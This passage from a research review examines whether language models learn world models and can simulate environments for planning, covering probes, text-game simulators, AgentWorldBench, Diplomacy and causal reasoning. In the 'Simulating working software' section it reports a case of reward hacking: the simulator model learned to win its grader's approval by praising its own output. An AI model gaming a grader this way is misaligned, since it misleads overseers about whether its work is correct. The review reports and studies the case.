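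For example, suppose a game has two columns, A and B, that hold up to two discs each, and a move drops a disc into a column that isn't full. The histories "A, B" and "B, A" lead to the same state, so a model that has learned the game must allow the same moves after both. The histories "A" and "B" lead to different states, but the legal next moves are the same because both columns are still open. The states differ in which two-move sequences can follow, since "A, A" is legal after "B" but illegal after "A".

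Testing single moves can easily miss such differences. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next-token predictions are always right has recovered the automaton, but a model can be right almost always without tracking the state. Their example is a game with seven columns that are each 1,000 discs high. A model that picks a column at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

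Their test gives two main scores. Compression is the share of pairs of histories leading to the same state for which the model allows the same continuations. Distinction recall is computed on pairs leading to different states. Of the continuations that are valid after one history but not the other, it is the share that the model allows after the first and rejects after the second. In the experiments on maps, a continuation counted as allowed if the model gave every token in it a probability above 1%. The test therefore checks which continuations a model treats as possible, so a model could pass it with badly calibrated probabilities.

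The researchers also tried it on a larger world, a graph of Manhattan's streets with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated turn-by-turn directions between them. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. The table shows the results for each.

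| | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

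All three models scored very well on the usual measures, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new trips. But the compression scores show that the models often allowed different continuations for two partial routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's directions implied. Even the map from the random-walk model contained streets with impossible orientations and links that would have to pass over other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct directions corrupted at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

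This matters for planning because a planner has to consider unusual actions, such as detours. When the researchers replaced each turn the shortest-route model chose, with 1% probability, with a random legal turn that still left a valid way to the destination, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%.

The random-walk model had more training data and more parameters than the shortest-route model, but the variety of actions in its data probably mattered more. The model trained on altered shortest routes was the same size as the random-walk model and was trained on 1.7 billion tokens, yet it handled detours no better than the small shortest-route model. The pattern was the same in Othello. A model trained on random games did well on both scores and played on almost perfectly after forced moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately.

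### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network might represent the state but not rely on it when it learns something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when a few examples are consistent with both.

One of their worlds is a line of five positions, where an agent can step left, step right or stay. From position 1, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to position 3. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained an existing network further on 100 labeled sequences. They then looked at how it labeled new sequences, and repeated this with 100 different sets of labels.

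The first score, for respecting state, measures how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end in the same position. The second, for distinguishing state, measures how well it avoids systematically giving the same label to sequences that end in different positions. A network that gave every sequence the same label would be perfect on the first score and fail the second. On both scales, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

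A transformer trained to predict moves on this line scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing between states, although its top prediction was always a legal move. A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. One with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict legal moves had not improved either score.

Pretraining on Othello moves still helped in a separate test, in which the researchers trained both transformers to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, and the one trained from scratch reached 75.4%. A low score on the inductive bias probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing about the state.

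This seems to be partly because the networks group boards by their legal next moves. They gave two different boards the same label more consistently when the boards had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. Such a board is enough for predicting the next move, but a planner looking several moves ahead needs the whole board to be right.

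### From positions to forces

In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had learned the physics behind them. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between a planet and its star is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

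where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further to output the size of this force. The training data included two labeled points from each test orbit. Since the masses don't change along an orbit, the network had only to work out how the force varies with distance.

To find the law behind the network's answers, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not depend on distance. For comparison, a simple method that was given the true state estimated each force from the most similar labeled cases. Symbolic regression on its estimates gave Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained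 enough information to recover the law.

A model can accurately forecast an undisturbed orbit without this law, but a planner deciding when to fire a spacecraft's engine needs something like it, because firing the engine changes the craft's path.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the design of the orbit model caused much of the failure. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token with a random initial vector, so the vectors for neighbouring bins were unrelated at the start of training. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Errors in position make it hard for the model to calculate a force that depends on distance.

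They made three changes. They gave the network continuous coordinates, so that nearby points had similar inputs. They added random noise to the past positions during training, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planet fell into its sun or flew off to infinity. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. In Newtonian mechanics, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one if the time steps are short.

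When the network was given only two positions, a linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, the R² fell to about 0.9, but the probe recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

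This reply shows that the orbit model's failure isn't a general limit on transformers, and that input form and context length affect what a network represents. It also shows that the model with the lowest prediction error may not be the one that represents the mechanism most accurately. But it doesn't show that a language model will find the right mechanism by itself. The researchers chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a company's software.

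Their evidence is also different because it comes from linear probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how a network generalises when it learns a new task. Force is also easy for a linear probe to recover here. Over short time steps, the planet's acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of its previous, current and next positions, so a network that represents two of these and predicts the third already has most of the information the probe needs. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data.

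### What a successful probe can show

Probes can succeed for reasons that have little to do with a world model. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2, Meta's 2023 language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that usually appear near it. These vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57, while the Llama-2 probes reached about 0.9. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which don't confuse people or places that share a name, matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on years of death. Word associations may therefore explain much of what looks like a map or a timeline.

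This objection is weaker against the Othello results. The same move can leave very different boards depending on what came before it, so a fixed vector for each move couldn't give the board with 99.6% accuracy. The editing experiments also show that the board representation affects the model's predictions.

Without an editing experiment, it is hard to know whether or how a network uses a fact that can be decoded from its activations. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on nested brackets, such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. A probe could estimate from the activations how deeply nested each position was. Removing the directions the probe used from the activations had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to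 its matching partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Further tests suggested that the nesting information helps the network find the partner, so the network may use it in a way the removal test missed.

Editing has a similar weakness, because an edit can push a network towards a particular answer without changing the state it works from. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) designed a test to distinguish these two effects in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained language models with about seven billion parameters to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the model's internal representation of the current state, left the written text alone and gave the model its next move.

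If the edit had changed the state, the model should apply the next move to the new state. One model did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the move, the result changed accordingly. The outcome therefore depended on both the state and the action, which is probably the closest that editing has come to showing an internal transition function.

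A popular steering method, however, can produce the right answer without recreating the model's usual internal state. The method adds an averaged vector to the activations to make a model perform a task such as translation. The effective vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the change that normally occurs when the model does the task. Inserting the model's normal activations for the task at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of inserting them at all the remaining layers.

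### From small models to large ones

The small networks learned a single world from millions of examples, whereas a large language model learns from text on many subjects and may have only its prompt to learn a new environment from. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that large language models also form belief states, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models, the largest with nine billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. Thirty of the processes were new, so the models had to work out their patterns from the prompt.

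After 5,000 to 10,000 letters, the predictions stopped improving. From then on, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief with one from another sequence, the predictions shifted to match it, but they did not when the researchers inserted a random belief. The smallest model did worse, and on some processes it predicted no better than an observer who remembered only the last letter.

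The researchers chose processes with little randomness, which these models could predict well, so the result may not hold for noisier ones. A belief also determines the next-letter probabilities, and the edits may have worked by changing only those. Balcells and colleagues made edits that left these probabilities unchanged and found that the effects still carried through to later layers, but they could not establish whether the extra information affects later predictions.

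The models' activations often contained enough information for better predictions than the models made. Qwen3.5-9B, the main model in the study, typically predicted about as well as an observer who remembered only the last three to five letters, although its activations usually held enough information to do better. If this is common, a language model's output probabilities may understate what its activations encode about a hidden state.

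The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studies a model trained on text in which researchers had hidden a variable with eight possible values. The paper reports that the model's activations contained a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief about the variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for similar patterns in Google's Gemma-2-9B without planting a variable. Of 13 promising groups of features, five passed at least one test for real belief-like structure, and none of the control groups did. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

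Large models can be incoherent in the same way as the small ones. Vafa and colleagues applied their automaton test to puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, which means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which statements were still possible. The 2025 paper also gave three models of that year, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions and ten examples of the force on it. Most of their estimates of the other forces were poor. The prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so the test partly measured whether the models could recognise the problem. Newer models may do better on both tests.

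For planning, the internal state also has to influence what an agent does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe could predict fairly well, from an agent's activations while it reasoned, how strongly the agent favoured one action over the others (rank correlation 0.77). The researchers then tried to control the agent's choice by editing the same activations, but none of their methods did so reliably. Other edits might work, according to the paper, so the failure doesn't show that the agent ignores this information.

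## Tests of whether large models predict the next state

The most direct way to test a large language model as a simulator is to give it a record of past actions and observations, add one more action, and compare its prediction with what the environment returned.

Ruoyao Wang and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), using small text games from the ByteSized32 collection. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most about 60% of the transitions that changed something in the game. At that rate, fewer than one in a hundred ten-step rollouts would be free of errors.

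### Five text environments

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in five environments. In ALFWorld, an agent moves objects around a house, and in SciWorld, it does simple science experiments. TextWorld is a set of text adventures, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. In StableToolBench, the model has to write what a software service would return when an agent calls it.

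The researchers prompted seven commercial models, first with no examples and then with three. They also fine-tuned two smaller open models on records of GPT-4o acting as the agent in each environment, with 40,000 episodes for each of the three games and 70,000 for WebShop. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the real observation and correctly stated whether the agent had completed its task. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for some of the models.

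| | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 45 | 41 | 0.4 | 57 | 0 |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35 | 13 | 9 | 46 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65 | 57 | 18 | 59 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, three examples | 64 | 56 | 11 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67 | 49 | 44 | 66 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77 | 73 | 49 | 57 | 0 |
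| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 71 | 79 | 49 |

Without examples, GPT-5 scored below GPT-4o-mini, a much smaller and older model, in three of the five environments. GPT-5 probably knew at least as much about what happens when someone opens a drawer, but exact matching also requires the environment's own wording, which a model that has never seen ALFWorld has to guess. With three examples, GPT-5's score nearly doubled on ALFWorld and rose almost fivefold on TextWorld, which suggests that much of the problem was wording. This may not be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 still trailed GPT-4o-mini on SciWorld with three examples.

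Li and colleagues call the TextWorld scores a conservative lower bound because several wordings can describe the same state. On StableToolBench they added a more lenient score, F1, which measures word overlap between the prediction and the real response. The fine-tuned model scored 79% and the prompted models 6% to 14%, so the prompted models got most of the content wrong there, as well as the wording.

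The near-perfect scores on ALFWorld and SciWorld also depend on the full description of the starting state that the researchers gave the simulator. This description could include things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer, which largely removes the need for a belief state. The simulator had no such description in TextWorld and WebShop, where even the fine-tuned models got more than a fifth of their predictions wrong.

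More data helped mainly in varied environments. Accuracy in the three games levelled off at about 20,000 episodes. Accuracy on WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes, and on StableToolBench it was still improving at 160,000 examples. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough to learn the main rules of the three games.

### How errors add up

A planner often needs predictions several steps ahead, which the model must base on its own earlier predictions. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a rollout of T steps contains no error is p^T.

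| Accuracy per step | 10 steps without an error | 50 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 79% | 9% | less than 0.001% |

For 90% of 50-step rollouts to be free of errors, accuracy would have to be about 99.8% per step.

To find out how much such errors matter, Li and colleagues had agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. For example, GPT-5 completed 91% of ALFWorld tasks in the real game, and the actions it chose inside the simulator completed 87% when replayed there, a ratio of 0.95.

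Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 on ALFWorld, 0.91 on SciWorld, 0.92 on TextWorld and 0.67 on WebShop. The WebShop ratio is much higher than the formula would suggest, because with 79% accuracy per step, only 31% of rollouts would complete even five steps without an error.

Task success can fall less than exact accuracy because many errors don't affect the task. A simulated results page may list the wrong shoes at the bottom but show the right pair at the top. An agent can also recover from some errors, for instance by searching again. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a simulator is perfect in nine episodes out of ten and 90% accurate per step in the tenth. Its average accuracy is 99%, and 90% of its 50-step rollouts contain no error, compared with 61% if the errors were spread evenly.

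The consistency ratio compares overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. On SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46% of tasks inside the simulator and in 58% when its actions were replayed, so the simulator had reported failure for some plans that worked. The ratio is also not very informative when an agent rarely succeeds. GPT-4o-mini scored a perfect 1.00 on ALFWorld by completing 7.7% of tasks in each condition.

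Errors can also do far more damage than the formula predicts, because a model that has made a mistake may treat it as true in later predictions. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an ALFWorld simulator that was prompted but not fine-tuned. An agent completed 97% of tasks in the simulator, but only 3% of those action sequences worked in the real game. The same agent completed 93% of tasks when it played the real game directly.

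In one example, the agent tried to "put" a tissue box somewhere. The real game doesn't accept that command, because the right verb is "move". The simulator's output showed the box in place, and all its later output was consistent with that. An agent in such a simulator has no reason to try another verb, so it can repeat the mistake across tasks.

Long and colleagues then gave the simulator notes compiled from 40 recorded games and a running record of the current state. The share of tasks that agents completed inside the simulator fell to 88%, but 85% of their action sequences worked in the real game. A high success rate in simulation is therefore poor evidence that a plan will work unless someone has checked the simulator against the real environment.

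### Which actions the simulator has seen

Like the street-map models in the previous section, these simulators did worse on unusual actions. Li and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-4o's behaviour. Weaker agents, which wander more, tended to have lower ratios, and GPT-4o-mini's ratio on WebShop was only 0.16.

A smaller experiment on SciWorld compared training on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o with training on 4,000 episodes divided equally among four agents. The mixed data raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, from 0.49 to 0.81. This result is based on few successes, since GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded in only 6% and 10% of tasks. A planner that considers many poor actions before choosing a good one can also require its simulator to predict the results of actions unlike those in its training data.

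Starting each WebShop rollout with real search results also helped, raising GPT-4o's ratio from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator no longer had to generate the shop's stock without any data on it.

### What the agents gained

In WebShop, checkout is irreversible and ends the task. Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 18% to 33%. Stronger agents gained less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 61% to 65% with up to four checks, and GPT-5 from 51% to 54%.

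More checking did not always help. GPT-5's gain shrank to half a percentage point with up to 50 checks. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks fill the record with unusual material and change how the agent behaves, making the simulator's predictions less reliable.

The simulators were also useful for training agents. On SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated episodes did as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones. Training a model to predict an environment before training it to act there also raised its success rates on ALFWorld and SciWorld.

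### Simulating working software

The five environments are simpler than most software that agents use. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, whose terminal simulation appeared in the first section, covers seven domains: terminals, software engineering, web search, websites, Android phones, desktop computers and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and software. For the screen-based domains, the model predicts a text description of the screen instead of an image.

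The Qwen team trained it in three stages. The first was ordinary next-token training on recorded interactions and on specialist texts in subjects such as law and medicine, since simulating a hospital's software requires some medical knowledge. During this stage, the team gave little weight to responses that mostly repeated the agent's request. The second stage used about 7,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning about what an environment would do. The third was reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward coming from another language model that graded each prediction and 10% from programs that checked it.

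The model learned to exploit the grader by adding praise for its own simulated output, such as a remark that every field was correctly filled in. The team countered this with the checking programs and stricter grading rules. The episode shows that a world model trained on a grader's judgments may learn to produce text that the grader rates as correct, whether or not it is.

The accompanying test, AgentWorldBench, has 2,170 cases taken from real sessions. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real response and grades its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Content that the history determines, such as the text of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly, while a process number or timestamp only has to be plausible. This avoids the main weakness of exact matching, but the result is an average grade from 0 to 100, so a result of 60 doesn't mean 60% of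 the predictions were right.

| | Qwen-AgentWorld (397B) | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected tools | 68 | 70 | 55 |
| Software engineering | 68 | 66 | 64 |
| Desktop computers | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Terminals | 58 | 54 | 59 |
| Websites | 51 | 52 | 55 |
| Web search | 38 | 37 | 35 |
| Average of all seven | 58.7 | 58.3 | 56.6 |

The specialised model had the highest average of the 16 or so models tested, but it led GPT-5.4 by less than half a point. Its training used the same grading criteria as the test, which may have helped. The differences between domains are larger and more informative. All the models did worst on web search, where the response depends on what is on the web that day. Factual accuracy was the lowest of the five grades and stayed the lowest throughout the reinforcement learning.

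Some of what the model learned carried over between domains. In one experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone raised the terminal score from 33 to 47 and the web search score from 20 to 32. The Qwen team attributes the web search gain to general knowledge of how environments respond to actions, but part of it could have come from learning what the grader rewards.

### A training ground that need not be accurate

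The Qwen team also trained agents inside the simulator and tested them in real environments. Training on 4,000 simulated office and coding workflows raised the agents' scores from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the first score rose only to 66.7 and the second did not improve.

Practice in the plain simulator did not improve an agent's use of connected tools. The agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a test that spans 32 applications, went from 32.4% to 31.5%. It reached 36.1% when the simulator also had a description of the hidden state and instructions to introduce particular difficulties, such as errors and incomplete results.

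In the web search experiment, the team had the simulator generate fictional worlds, complete with web pages and statistics, and trained an agent to search them. The agent's score on a real search test rose from 34 to 50, while an agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine reached 46. The team deliberately left details out of the simulated search results, so the first agent learned to open and read pages, while the second learned to rely on the short summaries.

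The simulator's predictions were least accurate for web search, and here every fact was made up. The agent's improvement is therefore weak evidence that the simulator predicts the real world well. Training can succeed if the simulator rewards good habits, but choosing an action requires correctly predicting what that action will do.

Learning to predict can also improve an agent directly. After reinforcement learning on single-step prediction alone, a Qwen model's success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 33% to 40%, and the share of correct predictions in its reasoning rose from 70% to 78%. One task was to fix a mail server that was rejecting messages. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would consult its routing table before checking whether the recipient existed, and it tried routing changes until time ran out. After the training, it predicted the correct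 order and repaired the list of recipients.

### When other people are acting too

In all of these tests, the agent is the only one making decisions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies two settings with more than one decision-maker. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. On Polymarket, people trade on the outcomes of future events.

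If h is the history, a the agent's action and u the actions of everyone else, the probability of the next observation o is

P(o | h, a) = Σ P(u | h, a) P(o | h, a, u), summing over the possible u

The last two factors are what the others are likely to do and how the world responds once everyone has acted. To separate them, the researchers tested each model on Diplomacy, first with everyone's orders and then with only the agent's own. The table shows how often each model predicted the whole board correctly.

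| | Everyone's orders given | Only the agent's orders given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted without examples | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on game records | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Assuming every order given succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |

GPT-6-Sol, one of the newest models with published results of this kind, did no better than the simple assumption in the bottom row. It did place more individual units correctly when it had everyone's orders, but a board counts as wrong if even one unit is misplaced. In phases with little interaction between players, the fine-tuned model was right every time with everyone's orders and 40% of the time with only the agent's. In the movement phases, where orders often conflict, the figures were 31% and less than 2%.

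No model could score highly on the Diplomacy test. If each of the six other players were choosing between two equally likely sets of orders, even a perfect predictor would name the right combination only once in 64 attempts. A planner in this situation needs a probability distribution over boards, but the models had to predict a single board. The low scores show how much depends on the other players, but not how close the models came to the best possible forecast.

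Diplomacy also provides a direct measurement of how errors build up. Ni and colleagues compared the models' fifth prediction in a sequence when they were given the true previous board with their fifth prediction when they had only their own predictions to work from. When the models were given every player's orders, GPT-6-Sol's F1 score for placing units fell from 96 with the true board to 83 without it, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 98 to 94. When they were given only the agent's orders, both scores fell from about 87 to about 55.

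These errors made plans look better than they were. Ni and colleagues had an agent play ten phases against six computer opponents, and counted a game as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. When the models were not given the other players' orders, the agent succeeded more often in games simulated by GPT-6-Sol and the fine-tuned models than in the real game. Plans from those simulations, replayed in the real game, succeeded much less often than plans the agent had made in the real game. The replay is a harsh test, since a real player would adjust after each phase, but an agent that relied on the simulated success rate would still have been overconfident.

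The difference was smaller in the market tests. A fine-tuned model correctly predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay the same over the next hour 66% of the time with everyone's trades and 60% with only the agent's. The agent's order was often large enough to move the price by itself, so the other traders mattered less.

### Working out unknown rules

An agent may also have to work out how an environment behaves by trying things. Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, tested this with hidden automata, which the previous section described as worlds with a finite list of states and fixed rules. Each automaton accepts some strings of the letters a and b and rejects the rest. The agent can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton. If the proposal is wrong, the agent receives a string that one automaton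 accepts and the other rejects.

In an easy case, the automaton accepted every string that contained a "b". Gemini 3.1 Pro first proposed an automaton that accepts nothing and received the counterexample "bba", which should be accepted. It then proposed one that accepts everything and received "aaa", which should be rejected. Its third proposal was correct. A standard algorithm for this problem took nine queries.

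Larger automata were much harder. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 85% of cases with four or five states, but no model succeeded in more than 25% of cases with eight or nine. Standard algorithms solved every case, and the models were allowed up to twice as many queries as the better of two such algorithms needed. The three models that ran without step-by-step reasoning, including GPT-5.4 in that mode, solved no cases with four or more states.

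In some failures, the model's questions did not yield enough information to identify the automaton. In others, the model had collected enough answers for a standard algorithm to find the right automaton, but could not find it itself. The models also increasingly asked questions whose answers they already had, or proposed automata that earlier answers ruled out. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model wasted a fifth of its queries in these ways.

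Menaged and colleagues kept the questions and answers in the prompt but discarded the model's reasoning after each step, which probably made the task harder. They also did not test models released since June 2026. Still, a nine-state automaton is tiny compared with a company's software, and its rules are fixed and deterministic. An agent that can write programs could run a standard algorithm instead of doing the inference itself.

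### Rules, facts and amounts

Current models predict best when fixed rules and visible facts determine the outcome. They do worse when the outcome depends on exact quantities, other people's choices, or facts about the particular environment that aren't in the prompt.

The newest results on AgentWorldBench suggest that missing facts are a large part of the problem. Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 56 on terminals and 54 on websites, about the same as the best models in the Qwen team's tests. Giving it the notes from recorded sessions and the running record of the state raised those scores to 65 and 60, and its score on a simulated employee-benefits portal from 89 to 98. In the terminal tests, examples from past sessions helped more than general rules derived from them, which suggests the model knew how terminals work in general but needed to see what this kind of session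 looks like.

Fine-tuning can supply the same sort of knowledge. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on the results of nearly 500,000 machine-learning programs. The model then predicted what new programs would print, including any error messages. Another language model judged 78% of its predictions to match the real output, compared with 41% for the better of two much larger prompted models. The new programs addressed the same 17 tasks as the training programs, so the result doesn't show that the model could handle an unfamiliar task.

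The prompted models were worse at predicting quantities. The better one predicted a program's validation score to within 5% only 19% of the time. The fine-tuned model did so 78% of the time, but guessing the typical score for each task would have been that close 55% of the time. Much of the fine-tuned model's advantage over the prompted models may therefore come from having learned these typical scores.

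*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a strategy game about competing civilisations, and finds a similar weakness. The researchers changed one thing in a saved game, such as a civilisation's treasury, and continued the game with and without the change. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nine of the eleven predicted its size so poorly that they would have scored better by predicting no effect. The models also changed their forecasts about as much after real edits as after placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect.

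## Tests of causal reasoning

A planner that relies on records of other people's actions can misjudge the effects of its own, as in the example of the engineers who updated only healthy servers. Researchers have therefore built separate tests of whether language models can work out the effects of actions.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels: what one observation suggests about another, what will happen if someone acts, and what would have happened if they had acted differently. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference between the first two with Pearl's example of a garden sprinkler.

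Suppose the dry and wet seasons each last half the year. A timer runs the sprinkler on 90% of dry-season days and 10% of wet-season days. It rains on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days. Rain always makes the path slippery. On days without rain, the sprinkler makes it slippery 20% of the time. The table gives the chance of a slippery path.

| | Sprinkler off | Sprinkler on |
|---|---|---|
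| Someone sees it in this state | 55% | 32% |
| Someone sets it to this state | 35% | 48% |

Anyone who only watched would find the path slippery less often when the sprinkler was on, because the timer mostly turns it on in the dry season. But turning the sprinkler on makes the path more likely to be slippery. The two calculations differ in one term:

P(slippery | on) = Σ P(season | on) P(slippery | on, season)

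P(slippery | do(on)) = Σ P(season) P(slippery | on, season)

Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, but turning it on is not.

The third level, called counterfactual, concerns a particular case. Suppose the sprinkler was on yesterday and the path was slippery. With the sprinkler off, the path would have been slippery only if it had rained. The chance that it rained, given what happened, is 0.15/0.32, or 47%.

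A transition function predicts the effects of actions, which puts it at the second level of the causal hierarchy, intervention. An agent can choose its next action without counterfactuals, although they would help it work out which of its past actions caused a failure.

A language model could answer a question about an action's effect in three ways. It could recall from text that sprinklers make paths wet. It could calculate the effect from the relevant probabilities and a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Or it could discover the effect by turning the sprinkler on and off and looking at the path. In a familiar environment, a planner may only need to recall effects. It has to calculate them when several influences combine, or when its records come from people who had reasons for acting as they did. It has to discover them when nobody has written down how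 the environment works.

### How text carries causal knowledge

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, start from a theorem that observations can't determine what an action would do without causal assumptions. They then point out that a language model can get around this limit because text can state those assumptions. A researcher might analyse measurements from many places to establish that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia.

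Text also includes the results of interventions. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a scientific paper describes what researchers changed and what happened next, and that an account of debugging does the same for a program. These results are still experimental even though the language model did not run the experiments.

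Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn how to experiment from records of an expert's experiments. In one environment, five variables, A to E, influenced each other in ways that changed each episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one variable as large as possible. They trained a network to imitate the expert, leaving out every case in which D influenced E, even indirectly. They then let the network run its own experiments in new environments where E depended mainly on D. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched simple rules based on correlations.

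This is consistent with the prize and frog example, where the expert knew something the records left out. Here the expert learned about each environment by experimenting, so the records contained the information behind its choices.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In its game, either colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which feature mattered. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these features. The model could still succeed when the third one mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected examples that worked well for the first two features, and the game allowed few possible experiments. The result therefore shows that a model can learn some experimental strategy from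 text prediction, but it doesn't show how reliable that strategy is.

### The dispute over recall

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did better than the best statistical methods on several public tests of causal judgment. The language models were given the names of two variables and had to identify which one causes the other, whereas the statistical methods used only the data. *LMPriors* (2022) combined the two approaches on the Tübingen pairs, a standard collection of causes and effects, and beat the best purely statistical result of 83.3%.

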